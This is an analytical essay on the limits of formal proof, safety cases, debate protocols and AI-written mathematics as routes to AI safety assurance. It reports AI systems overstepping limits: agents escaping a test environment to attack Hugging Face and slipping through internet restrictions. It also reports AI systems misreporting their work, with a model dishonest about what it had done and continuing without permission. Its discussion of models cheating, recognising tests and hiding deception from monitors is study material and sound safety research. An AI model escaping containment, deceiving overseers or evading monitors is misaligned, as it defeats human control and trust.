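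It is also much easier to say what a bridge should do than what an AI should do. Aaronson raised this difficulty about theorems that would let a weak checker supervise a powerful AI. These theorems all require the claim being checked to be stated mathematically. Of stating "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" that way, he asked, "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?" Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, though proposals exist. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning them from data. But a learned specification, like a learned model, may fail in the unfamiliar situations for which people wanted a proof.

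In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, began Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to build such a system that these researchers have been involved in. David Dalrymple directed the programme. ARIA described its goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. It was meant to provide safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

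ARIA has since abandoned a large part of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped a competition to fund a team that would train AI for the programme. General-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought they would soon have most of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would choose no winner.

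By May 2026 Nora Ammann, another of the proposal's authors, was the programme's director. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that the £18 million set aside for training went to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks it less likely that countries will agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. The programme is now applying its work to cybersecurity first and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

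One of these reasons is the speed of AI progress and the other is politics; neither is a mathematical failure. But Ammann also admits that a direct proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She prefers to look for certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies the desired property.

The standard example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until a system settles down. Suppose engineers can show that, whatever state a power grid is in, its controller reduces the deviation from the correct frequency by at least 10% each second. Then any deviation, however large, will be below 1% of its original size after 44 seconds. Engineers don't have to simulate every starting point or explain what each part of the controller does. If the controller is a neural network,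 an AI system can search for a suitable quantity, and a small, trusted program can check that it falls everywhere.

This is a worst-case guarantee about a trained network, at least within the world model. It depends on having a number that measures how far the system is from where it should be, such as the frequency of a power grid. There is no comparable number for a conversation with a chatbot.

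The programme has therefore moved towards proofs about software, including software that AI systems write. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, one with a proof that its code meets its specification. It would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the public internet. The US defence research agency DARPA had shown about a decade earlier that verified software could be meaningfully secure, and AI might now make such software cheaper and faster to produce. ARIA also expects proofs to help in training AI to write code. Requiring a proof that a program is correct in every case prevents an AI from succeeding with code that handles only the tested cases.

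### What worst-case theory rules out

Worst-case theory also shows limits on what can be assured. Deciding whether any input makes a network produce a given bad output is NP-hard, and a backdoor may be undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no filter with much less computing power than the model can block every disguised harmful request.

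These results are as bad for red-teamers as for theorists. A red-teamer is looking for an input that produces a bad output, and if NP-hard problems are as hard as most theorists believe, no fast search will always find one when it exists. But the red-teamer needs only one such input, whereas a proof that there are none has to cover every input.

Even if checking neural networks is hard in the worst case, the networks that companies train may be easier to check, just as the simplex algorithm is usually fast despite its slow worst case. Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds about their transformers without a method that works on every network. Developers could also design a system to be easy to check, as people do when they write verified software.

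Still, this optimism is safest when nothing has pushed the network towards being hard to inspect. Suppose a developer uses a detector to find deceptive behaviour and trains the model until the detector is silent. Training may remove the deception, or it may leave the kinds that the detector misses. Similarly, when developers have penalised cheating, models have sometimes learned to cheat more cleverly. A model capable enough to use cryptography could also hide information on purpose. The worst case would then matter even if typical networks were easy to inspect, because training or the model itself would have selected for it.

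It may be true that only a proof can give worst-case assurance, and also that no proof is available. A developer who accepts the argument has a reason to want theory to succeed, but the argument doesn't show that it is likely to.

### Safety cases

Other engineers rarely have worst-case assurance either. To show by test flights alone that a type of aircraft crashes less than once in a billion hours, its maker would need about three billion flight hours without a crash. A thousand planes flying day and night would take more than 340 years to do this. Instead, engineers test the parts, calculate how failures could combine, and study what went wrong in earlier aircraft. They put this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

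*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain in this way why their systems don't pose an unacceptable risk. The simplest explanation is that the model isn't capable of doing the harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. A developer can support it with experiments, because a model that fails at every step of an attack, even when experts help it, is unlikely to carry one out alone. But once the model becomes capable, the developer must instead argue that it won't attack anything or that something will stop it, and rare or hidden failures matter again.

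In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. On 28 September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI described as "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that such a case would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

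The guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave, contain it and monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. Under them, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and should set thresholds at which such recognition would block a run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that somebody outside the training team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case, and that the team must answer it. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, a plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect.

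None of this is a proof. The written dissent comes closest to the checking a proof gets, but the person who writes it, like a referee, can only object to problems they think of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi raises a similar concern about relying on lists of known risks. He thinks following all the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

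The same weeks provided some evidence for testing. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on internal tests. It was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking for permission. But these failures were frequent and the model didn't hide them well enough to pass, so the episode is only weak evidence that testing would catch the rare or well-hidden failures that worry theorists.

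The case for combining evidence rests on multiplying failure rates, as Barak does for repeated monitors and Dalrymple and colleagues do for a car with several kinds of sensor. If testing, monitoring and containment each miss one dangerous action in a hundred, independently, only one in a million gets past all three. But suppose that one dangerous action in a thousand comes from a model that has recognised the test, disguised its reasoning and found a way out of its container. Each safeguard may still stop 99% of dangerous actions, but together they miss about one in a thousand rather than one in a million.

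Aircraft engineers also have to judge whether their safeguards are independent, but they can use physics and a long record of accidents to work out which parts fail together. An aircraft also doesn't behave differently because it is on a test flight. AI developers have much less evidence about which of their safeguards would fail together.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is trying to find out for OpenAI. It is one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with the company in November 2026. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine:

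- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' safeguards.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not get it to try.
- It has not tried while OpenAI's staff were using it.
- If it did reason about subversion, someone could detect this.

A clean record inside the company is reassuring only if OpenAI would have noticed an attempt at subversion, so it depends on the detection claim. Assessors can test detection by getting models to misbehave and seeing how often the monitors catch them, but this only measures detection of misbehaviour the assessors know how to produce. The claim about training concerns what the developers rewarded, so it doesn't require catching the model misbehaving. If it holds, there is less reason to expect hidden subversion. Apollo has a team of six and four months.

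OpenAI concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training it depends more on containment, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models look for ways out, but this test could miss a hole for the same reasons any other test could.

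A proof might be within reach for a claim like "no message leaves this cluster", which is about computers and cables and which people can specify far more precisely than "this model is honest". A verified firewall could support part of the claim, and the guarantee would hold however capable or deceptive the model was, as long as the hardware worked and the specification covered every way out. In September one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. A proof would have prevented that only if the people who wrote the specification had thought to include the route the agent took.

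## Debate: a theorem revised after an experiment

Containment limits the damage an untrustworthy AI can do, but people also want to use its answers, including those they cannot check themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge who knows less than either. Debate is probably the clearest case in alignment of theorists revising a theorem because of an experiment.

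### The rules and the theorem

Debate is a zero-sum game. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose a judge asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport or hear every possible argument about Alaska and Bali. If both debaters always choose their best reply, a single line of argument is evidence about all the others. This works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues wrote that experiments would have to settle whether that holds in any particular setting.

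Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a program that runs in polynomial time replaces the human judge. On its own, the program can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI may propose a solution for the program to check, the pair can handle NP, which includes many puzzles that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. If a second AI may reply, the program can determine whether the first has a statement that survives every possible objection. Each further turn extends the range of questions. With polynomially many turns, the range reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Their theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play by both debaters produces the right answer.

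Counting primes shows how a weak judge can do this. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (about a million). If Alice claims 82,026, she must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge therefore does some addition and one primality test, rather than about a million primality tests.

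In a debate over the number of primes below 2²⁰⁰, the judge needs only 200 splits. But Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take him around 10³⁰ steps. The theorem doesn't count these steps because it limits the judge's computing power but not the debaters'.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed. The programs revealed single pixels to a classifier that could see nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. This was an easy test, since an honest debater who sees the whole image can find an informative pixel without an enormous calculation.

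### Trials with human debaters

Language models in 2018 could not hold a serious debate, so people debated instead. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. In the trials, debaters argued about physics problems, with one side defending a wrong answer.

Dishonest debaters soon found they could win by avoiding precise answers, or by making an ambiguous statement and later claiming whichever meaning suited them. The researchers changed the rules to stop this. Under one new rule, cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what was argued afterward, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit.

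One problem survived all the changes, and Barnes and Christiano called it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of them false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false step. A judge who checks 100 different steps at random will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten, just as if the argument were sound. The honest debater can insist that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument.

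Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*. Anyone who could always tell which claim to attack could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a careful judge, who could learn that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. Their physics examples, such as an iceberg and a ball on a string, are more worrying because the dishonest arguments look much like honest ones.

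In their recipe, a debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats these steps for the sub-claim. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove almost anything.

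The trials violated the 2018 theorem's assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, so they did not refute it. An unlimited debater would have found the false step. Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to be unlimited, but they had hoped that a model's learned shortcuts would let it work through an enormous argument. They now considered that hope overly optimistic. They concluded that with limited debaters, the judge can trust only answers in a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are answers with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for a judge to check using some random choices.

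Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that such arguments were possible in theory. The trials added evidence that people could often construct them in ordinary English, about questions from physics. This evidence was informal, since nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, it turned a known gap in the theorem into the main problem for theorists to work on.

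### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that in their debate protocol an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. Alice writes out her reasoning in full, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Every step has to be small enough for Bob to check, so in the 1,000-step argument he can go through all of them and find the false one. If the reasoning has *T* steps, the honest debater does work of order *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*.

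The theorem models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. Since people disagree, in the main version the oracle answers yes with some probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the proportion who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

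In this version, small errors could add up. If Alice's probabilities are each off by a tenth of a percentage point, 1,000 such errors could together reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore also assumes that the probability of the final answer moves by at most *K* times the largest error in any single judgement. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*² but does not grow with the length of the argument.

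The number of human judgements doesn't grow, but it can still be large. With *K* equal to 1, the protocol as printed requires about 20 million of them on the disputed step, more than anyone could collect from paid raters. A more careful analysis could probably reduce that number, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different constants when they also checked their theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

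The more serious limitation is that Alice has to write everything down. A programming AI would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. Many experts could not do this for their own conclusions. Barnes and Christiano noted in 2020 that an expert may have good reason, from long experience, to be 90% confident but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding the questions that made debate most attractive.

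### What the judge has to define

According to Aaronson, debate was the direction OpenAI's alignment team was most excited about when it recruited him in 2022. The team asked him about theorems on weak verifiers, including IP = PSPACE. This theorem means that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a single all-powerful prover, even if the prover lies.

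Aaronson objected that somebody would first have to state "this AI will be nice" mathematically, which may be 90% of the problem. The 2023 paper supports this objection but offers a partial way round it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false when the computation can consult a black box. If human judgement is the black box, the theorem that OpenAI asked about doesn't apply. Two competing debaters can still help the verifier, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Nobody has to define "nice" in advance, since the judge can ask a person about the one step in dispute.

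But this moves much of the difficulty into the person's answer. Suppose an AI proposes a harmful plan, and people would approve each step if they saw it alone. An honest debater then has no step to object to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions. The theorem is useful because it shows how to use less human judgement, but until somebody answers that question, it gives no reason to think the judgement is good. I think Aaronson's 90% still mostly holds.

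### Asking for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) returned to arguments too long to write out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice chooses one and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They then split that claim, and continue until they reach one a human can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability is, but only if she gets the direction right. She also earns rewards along the way if she predicts how Bob's new probabilities will contradict his old ones.

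Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 1,000 smaller ones, and neither she nor Bob can find the false one. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false, which makes the original claim false, and that each has a 99.9% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, and she gains almost nothing. She would have to know which one is false to do better, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

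However, it could help a dishonest Bob, who might respond to a correct argument by doubting every claim a little and rejecting the conclusion. The theorem limits this with a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each sub-claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε.

Suppose a conclusion rests on three true claims, and Bob understates each by 10 percentage points. If any two of the claims are enough to support the conclusion, it loses at most 15 points, so ρ is 1.5. If all three are needed, it can lose 30 points, so ρ is 3.

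If the argument has six levels, with three claims under each claim, there are 729 claims at the bottom. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ⁶ debates before it gets a useful signal. That is about 11 debates if two claims out of three are always enough, but 729 if every claim is necessary, which is no better than checking the bottom claims at random. In many mathematical proofs, every claim is necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and keep debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, such as whether most studies of a drug found that it works.

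If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it, the theorem guarantees her a minimum average reward for honesty, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, some Bob with "comparable" computing power can keep her average reward low, even when her argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a correct but unstable argument, but it doesn't reward Alice for hiding that an argument is false.

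"Comparable" is a loose term here, because the bound on the size of Bob's computation includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 512 for three claims, about a billion for ten, and far too large to be practical for 1,000, so a long argument has to go through many small splits. The proof shows that a small enough Bob exists, but developers would have to find him through training, because the proof constructs him with a procedure that uses the correct answers, which nobody has.

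The guarantee is an average-case result. If training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice can't do better once Bob has adapted to her, she answers most questions correctly. In the six-level example with ρ at 1.5, a guarantee of 95% correct answers requires that the argument be unstable on no more than about one question in 1,700. The same limit applies to questions where Alice can't answer every sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the judge can always tell who is right, so their theorem doesn't give the worst-case guarantee that some people want from theory.

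An average-case guarantee could still be enough for some uses. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The safety case needs four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest once the company starts using it.
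- The company can tolerate some errors.

A debate theorem mainly supports the claim that an agent that is good at the debate game is honest. Developers would need other evidence for their other claims, including the claim that training explored enough strategies for the agent to become good at the game.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper was wrong. It defined stability using the conditional probability of each claim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each claim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the proof and became coauthors of the corrected version, which came out in July 2026. Aaronson's grant supports Li, so it has contributed to a result on debate. According to the acknowledgements, Lean also exposed gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

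### Tests with language models

Experimenters have mostly tested simpler forms of debate. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers, describes an experiment with about half of New York University's debate team. The debaters argued over questions about a story that the judge couldn't see. For comparison, other judges heard from a single "consultant", who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges did significantly better with debate, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The speaker cautioned that the experiment tested only one kind of task.

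In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in a similar set-up with a hidden text. According to Cairn Wiki, a secondary source, the human judges were 88% accurate, compared with a baseline of 60%. According to the same source, debate beat consultancy in another 2024 experiment, in which weak language models judged stronger ones. Both experiments used models far weaker than today's.

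These results are encouraging for debate, but they provide little evidence about the obfuscated arguments problem, in which neither debater can find the flaw in an argument that may have 1,000 steps. In the hidden-text experiments, the judge lacks a document, and an honest debater can often refute a lie by quoting from that document. A more direct test would use a judge who has all the material but is less able than the debaters, and questions on which a dishonest debater can build a long argument. The 2019 physics trials, which used human debaters, came closer to this.

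In the corrected version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still leave experiments with language models to future work, but they say how their theorem should change the design. Most experiments have given both debaters the same job, whereas here Alice should propose and defend an answer while Bob estimates how plausible each part is. Bob's estimates could come from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "true" and "false". Developers should also update Bob several times for each update to Alice, because the theorem assumes that Bob has adapted to Alice's current strategy before it changes.

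Even a successful experiment of this kind would not address the judge's own mistakes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines these mistakes. A language model writes speeches from two separate plans, one that fixes the evidence and the conclusion and another that controls how the speech connects them. Researchers can therefore change the rhetoric while keeping the facts the same. If the verdict changes too, the judge is responding to something other than the evidence, and a better rule for finding false steps won't correct that.

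## How long a theorem takes and how fast models change

Irving, Christiano and Amodei published the first debate theorem in 2018, and the corrected prover-estimator theorem came out in July 2026. Over those eight years, language models went from being unable to hold a serious debate to breaking into another company's computers.

Whether theory can help with the models of the next few years depends partly on how long it takes to find a proof, have other people check it, and turn it into a tool that a safety team can use.

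Finding a proof can take years. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the theorist Henry Yuen recalls spending a couple of years of graduate school on games for two players who share entangled particles but can't communicate. He studied how fast their chance of winning all *n* rounds shrinks as *n* grows, when they can't be sure of winning a single round. In 2016 he proved that it shrinks at least as fast as an inverse power of *n*. Whether it shrinks exponentially remained open and became one of his favourite problems.

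### Review times and the pace of models

The two main conferences in theoretical computer science, STOC and FOCS, each take submissions once a year, usually around November for STOC and April for FOCS. Authors normally get a decision after about three months, and the conference meets about seven months after the deadline. Someone who finishes a proof in May, just after the FOCS deadline, waits about nine months for a decision from STOC.

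Journals are slower and less predictable. On SciRev, a site where researchers report their experiences with journals, three authors describe waiting 20 to 25 weeks for a mathematics journal to reject their papers. One of them received no referee's report. Three reports are too few to show what is typical. Journals often take more than a year to accept a long paper, and accepted papers can then spend months in a backlog before they appear. In an extreme case, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it seven years later, in 2005.

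Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that rate, an author who submits a paper to STOC can expect about two new leading models before the decision and four before the conference.

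The comparison makes theory look slower than it is. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points in seven weeks. Its 90% confidence interval for the score of OpenAI's 2024 model o1 is nearly three points wide. A new top-scoring model may be barely better than the previous one, and a theorem that applies to one will often apply to both.

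None of the theorists who have described their move into alignment complains about slow journals or conferences, so any friction here is inferred from how long publication takes and how fast models change. Many of them avoid the wait by posting their work online before or instead of submitting it to a journal. The Alignment Research Center publishes results on its own website and cross-posts them to two forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, for comments. Online readers can check the proofs, but nobody has to. The mistake in the prover-estimator theorem stayed in the public version until Chen, Li and Xun found it.

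Theorists also have a new venue in ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that first met in Berkeley in 2024. The institute that Tsimerman and Critch founded plans to bypass journal review, a sign that some theorists find it too slow.

### Cumulant propagation, 2022 to 2026

ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, in an appendix to a paper on heuristic arguments. The version that beats sampling on wide random networks came in 2026. Most of the changes in the top position on Epoch's index happened between those two dates.

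The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has given an account which suggests that the work took so long because it lacked a precise target, not because proving things was slow. The overall algorithm is the one from 2022, but several details are new, and without them its error would be much larger. ARC says it discovered these details only because it had reoriented its research around outperforming random sampling. For much of the four years, then, it had a promising algorithm but no such target to reveal the flaws. ARC doesn't mention journal review as part of the process.

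Nobody can use the result yet. ARC would like to replace part of ordinary training with "mechanistic training", in which gradient descent reduces a mechanistic estimate of a model's loss instead of its loss on sampled inputs. If a dangerous event is so rare that it never comes up in ordinary training, nothing in that training pushes the model to avoid it. A mechanistic estimate might reveal how the event could happen, and training could then prevent it by giving up a little performance elsewhere. But this needs estimates that work on trained networks, and ARC says it is a long way from using them on frontier models. Even for random networks, no mechanistic estimate has matched sampling when the number of layers grows in proportion to the width.

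Better mathematics won't always shorten this last delay. Aaronson's watermark had both a theorem and a working prototype, and OpenAI still didn't deploy it.

### Does a theorem keep its value?

A defender of theory can reply that slowness matters less for theorems because a theorem proved in 2018 is still true, whereas a finding about one model may be useless once its developer replaces that model.

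But a true theorem can stop applying to anything people use. A theorem about one set of weights goes out of date as quickly as an experiment on them. The 3/*n* rule still holds, but the 0.1% bound that the testers got from it covers only the chatbot they tested. If the company retrains it, they have to start counting again. The proofs by Gross and colleagues concern 151 particular transformers, and if someone trained one of these further, its proof would no longer cover it.

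Changes in training can also make a theorem less relevant. The generalization bounds for language models limit how badly a model predicts text. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. The bounds are still correct, but they don't cover this additional training, which now accounts for more of what a frontier model does.

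Theorems that assume less tend to last longer. Aaronson's watermark requires only that a model assign probabilities to the next token and that the company control the sampler. Both conditions held for GPT-3 and still hold for most chatbots. The first could fail if companies switched to models that write a whole passage at once and then refine it.

There is some reason to think the broad assumptions will hold for a while. In 2016 Christiano guessed that developers might reach human-level AI with large neural networks and some form of reinforcement learning. He thinks this description fits 2026 well, and he expects the remaining changes on the way to superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years.

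Other theorems depend on unproved hypotheses about computation. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. Under ETH, the worst-case running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers assume ETH to prove that other problems have no fast algorithm. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic has since claimed a disproof too.

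If either disproof is right, the theorems built on ETH remain true, because each is only a claim about what follows if ETH holds. But they no longer show that any problem is hard. Ramamohan Paturi, one of the researchers who proposed ETH, told reporters that the existing work would not disappear. He has a point, because the proofs still show how hard these problems are relative to 3-SAT.

The practical effect may be small. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) for *n* variables. Taken literally, with natural logarithms, this beats the previous best bound of about 1.31ⁿ only when *n* is around a million or more. At that size, either algorithm would need more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. The undetectable backdoors and the limits on filters depend on cryptographic assumptions rather than ETH, but those assumptions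 are unproved too.

Experimental findings can also outlast the models they came from. Nobody uses Sparrow now, but developers can still learn from the fact that it wrote racist poetry. A finding that recurs in many models may be more useful to a safety team than a theorem whose assumptions no current model meets.

### Proofs written by AI

ETH had gone about 25 years without a disproof. OpenAI says its model found one on 16 October and that the proof checked in Lean the next day. If AI can produce proofs this quickly, the time it takes to prove a theorem, which theorists usually see as the main delay, could almost disappear.

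In February, OpenAI presented attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether they were correct without expert review. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *OpenAI Math*, Lance Fortnow (2026) lists 40 of the families under theoretical computer science, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of that field's best-known open problems. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, thinks this is pretty clearly the last year in which mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists will do research the way they always have.

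Computers have also made checking much faster. After Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture appeared in print, he and his colleagues needed until 2014 to finish a version that a computer could verify. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI says that its model solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours, and that formalizing and verifying the proof took another 17 hours.

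But only about 42% of the main results in the October release have Lean proofs. The repository includes a warning that some of the others "could have issues", and some did. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error in an argument that two of them had built on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

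A proof that passes in Lean still needs a human reader, because Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the argument in its paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. For ETH, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

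Human review has not sped up to match. Reviewers already take months over one paper, and they now have hundreds more to read. Paturi, his fellow ETH author Russell Impagliazzo and Ryan Williams of MIT are organizing an independent examination of the ETH proof. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported on 7 November, three weeks after Lean had accepted the proof, that there was still no verdict. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his own field, and only seven seemed relevant to him. Only one had a Lean proof.

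### Choosing the statement

If proofs become easy to produce, researchers will still have to decide what to prove. thezvi remarks in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that getting a result is often as simple as asking the right question and leaving the model to work. Asking the right question is much harder in alignment than in mathematics, where people have spent decades stating their open problems precisely.

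A model could immediately prove the speed and accuracy part of ARC's matching sampling principle, for example, because sampling itself meets both conditions. All the difficulty is in the word "mechanistic", and until someone defines it formally, there is nothing worth giving the model to prove.

However, a machine that proves theorems quickly can also refute bad conjectures quickly, which would help people find better ones. A model asked to prove the printed version of Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture might have exposed its flaw within hours. Irving has already learned from Lean in this way. If ARC could test a new definition every day instead of every few months, it might need far less than three years to find the right one.

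If models make proofs easier to produce, they could also help settle the dispute over whether every mathematical pattern has a reason. Fortnow's list includes a result about circulant Hadamard matrices, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. It doesn't include a proof of the Hadamard conjecture, the example that worried Matolcsi most. If a model did prove the conjecture, a short proof would support ARC's view that such patterns have short explanations, but Matolcsi's worry would remain if the model found only a thousand-page proof.

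Models may also learn to choose which statements to prove. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself posed some of the questions in the release, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when asked. But a question can be new and interesting to mathematicians even if its answer is no use to a safety team. Lean can't score that usefulness, and if developers train a model to propose questions that people find promising, it may learn to make them look promising. Christiano expects that conceptual work by AI may remain "slop" for some time, even while AI speeds up everything around it.

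Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families answers one of them, the model solved fewer than one in ten. That is impressive for a company that can publish whichever solutions its model finds. But a safety team usually has one particular question to answer, and an easier one may lack whatever made the original important.

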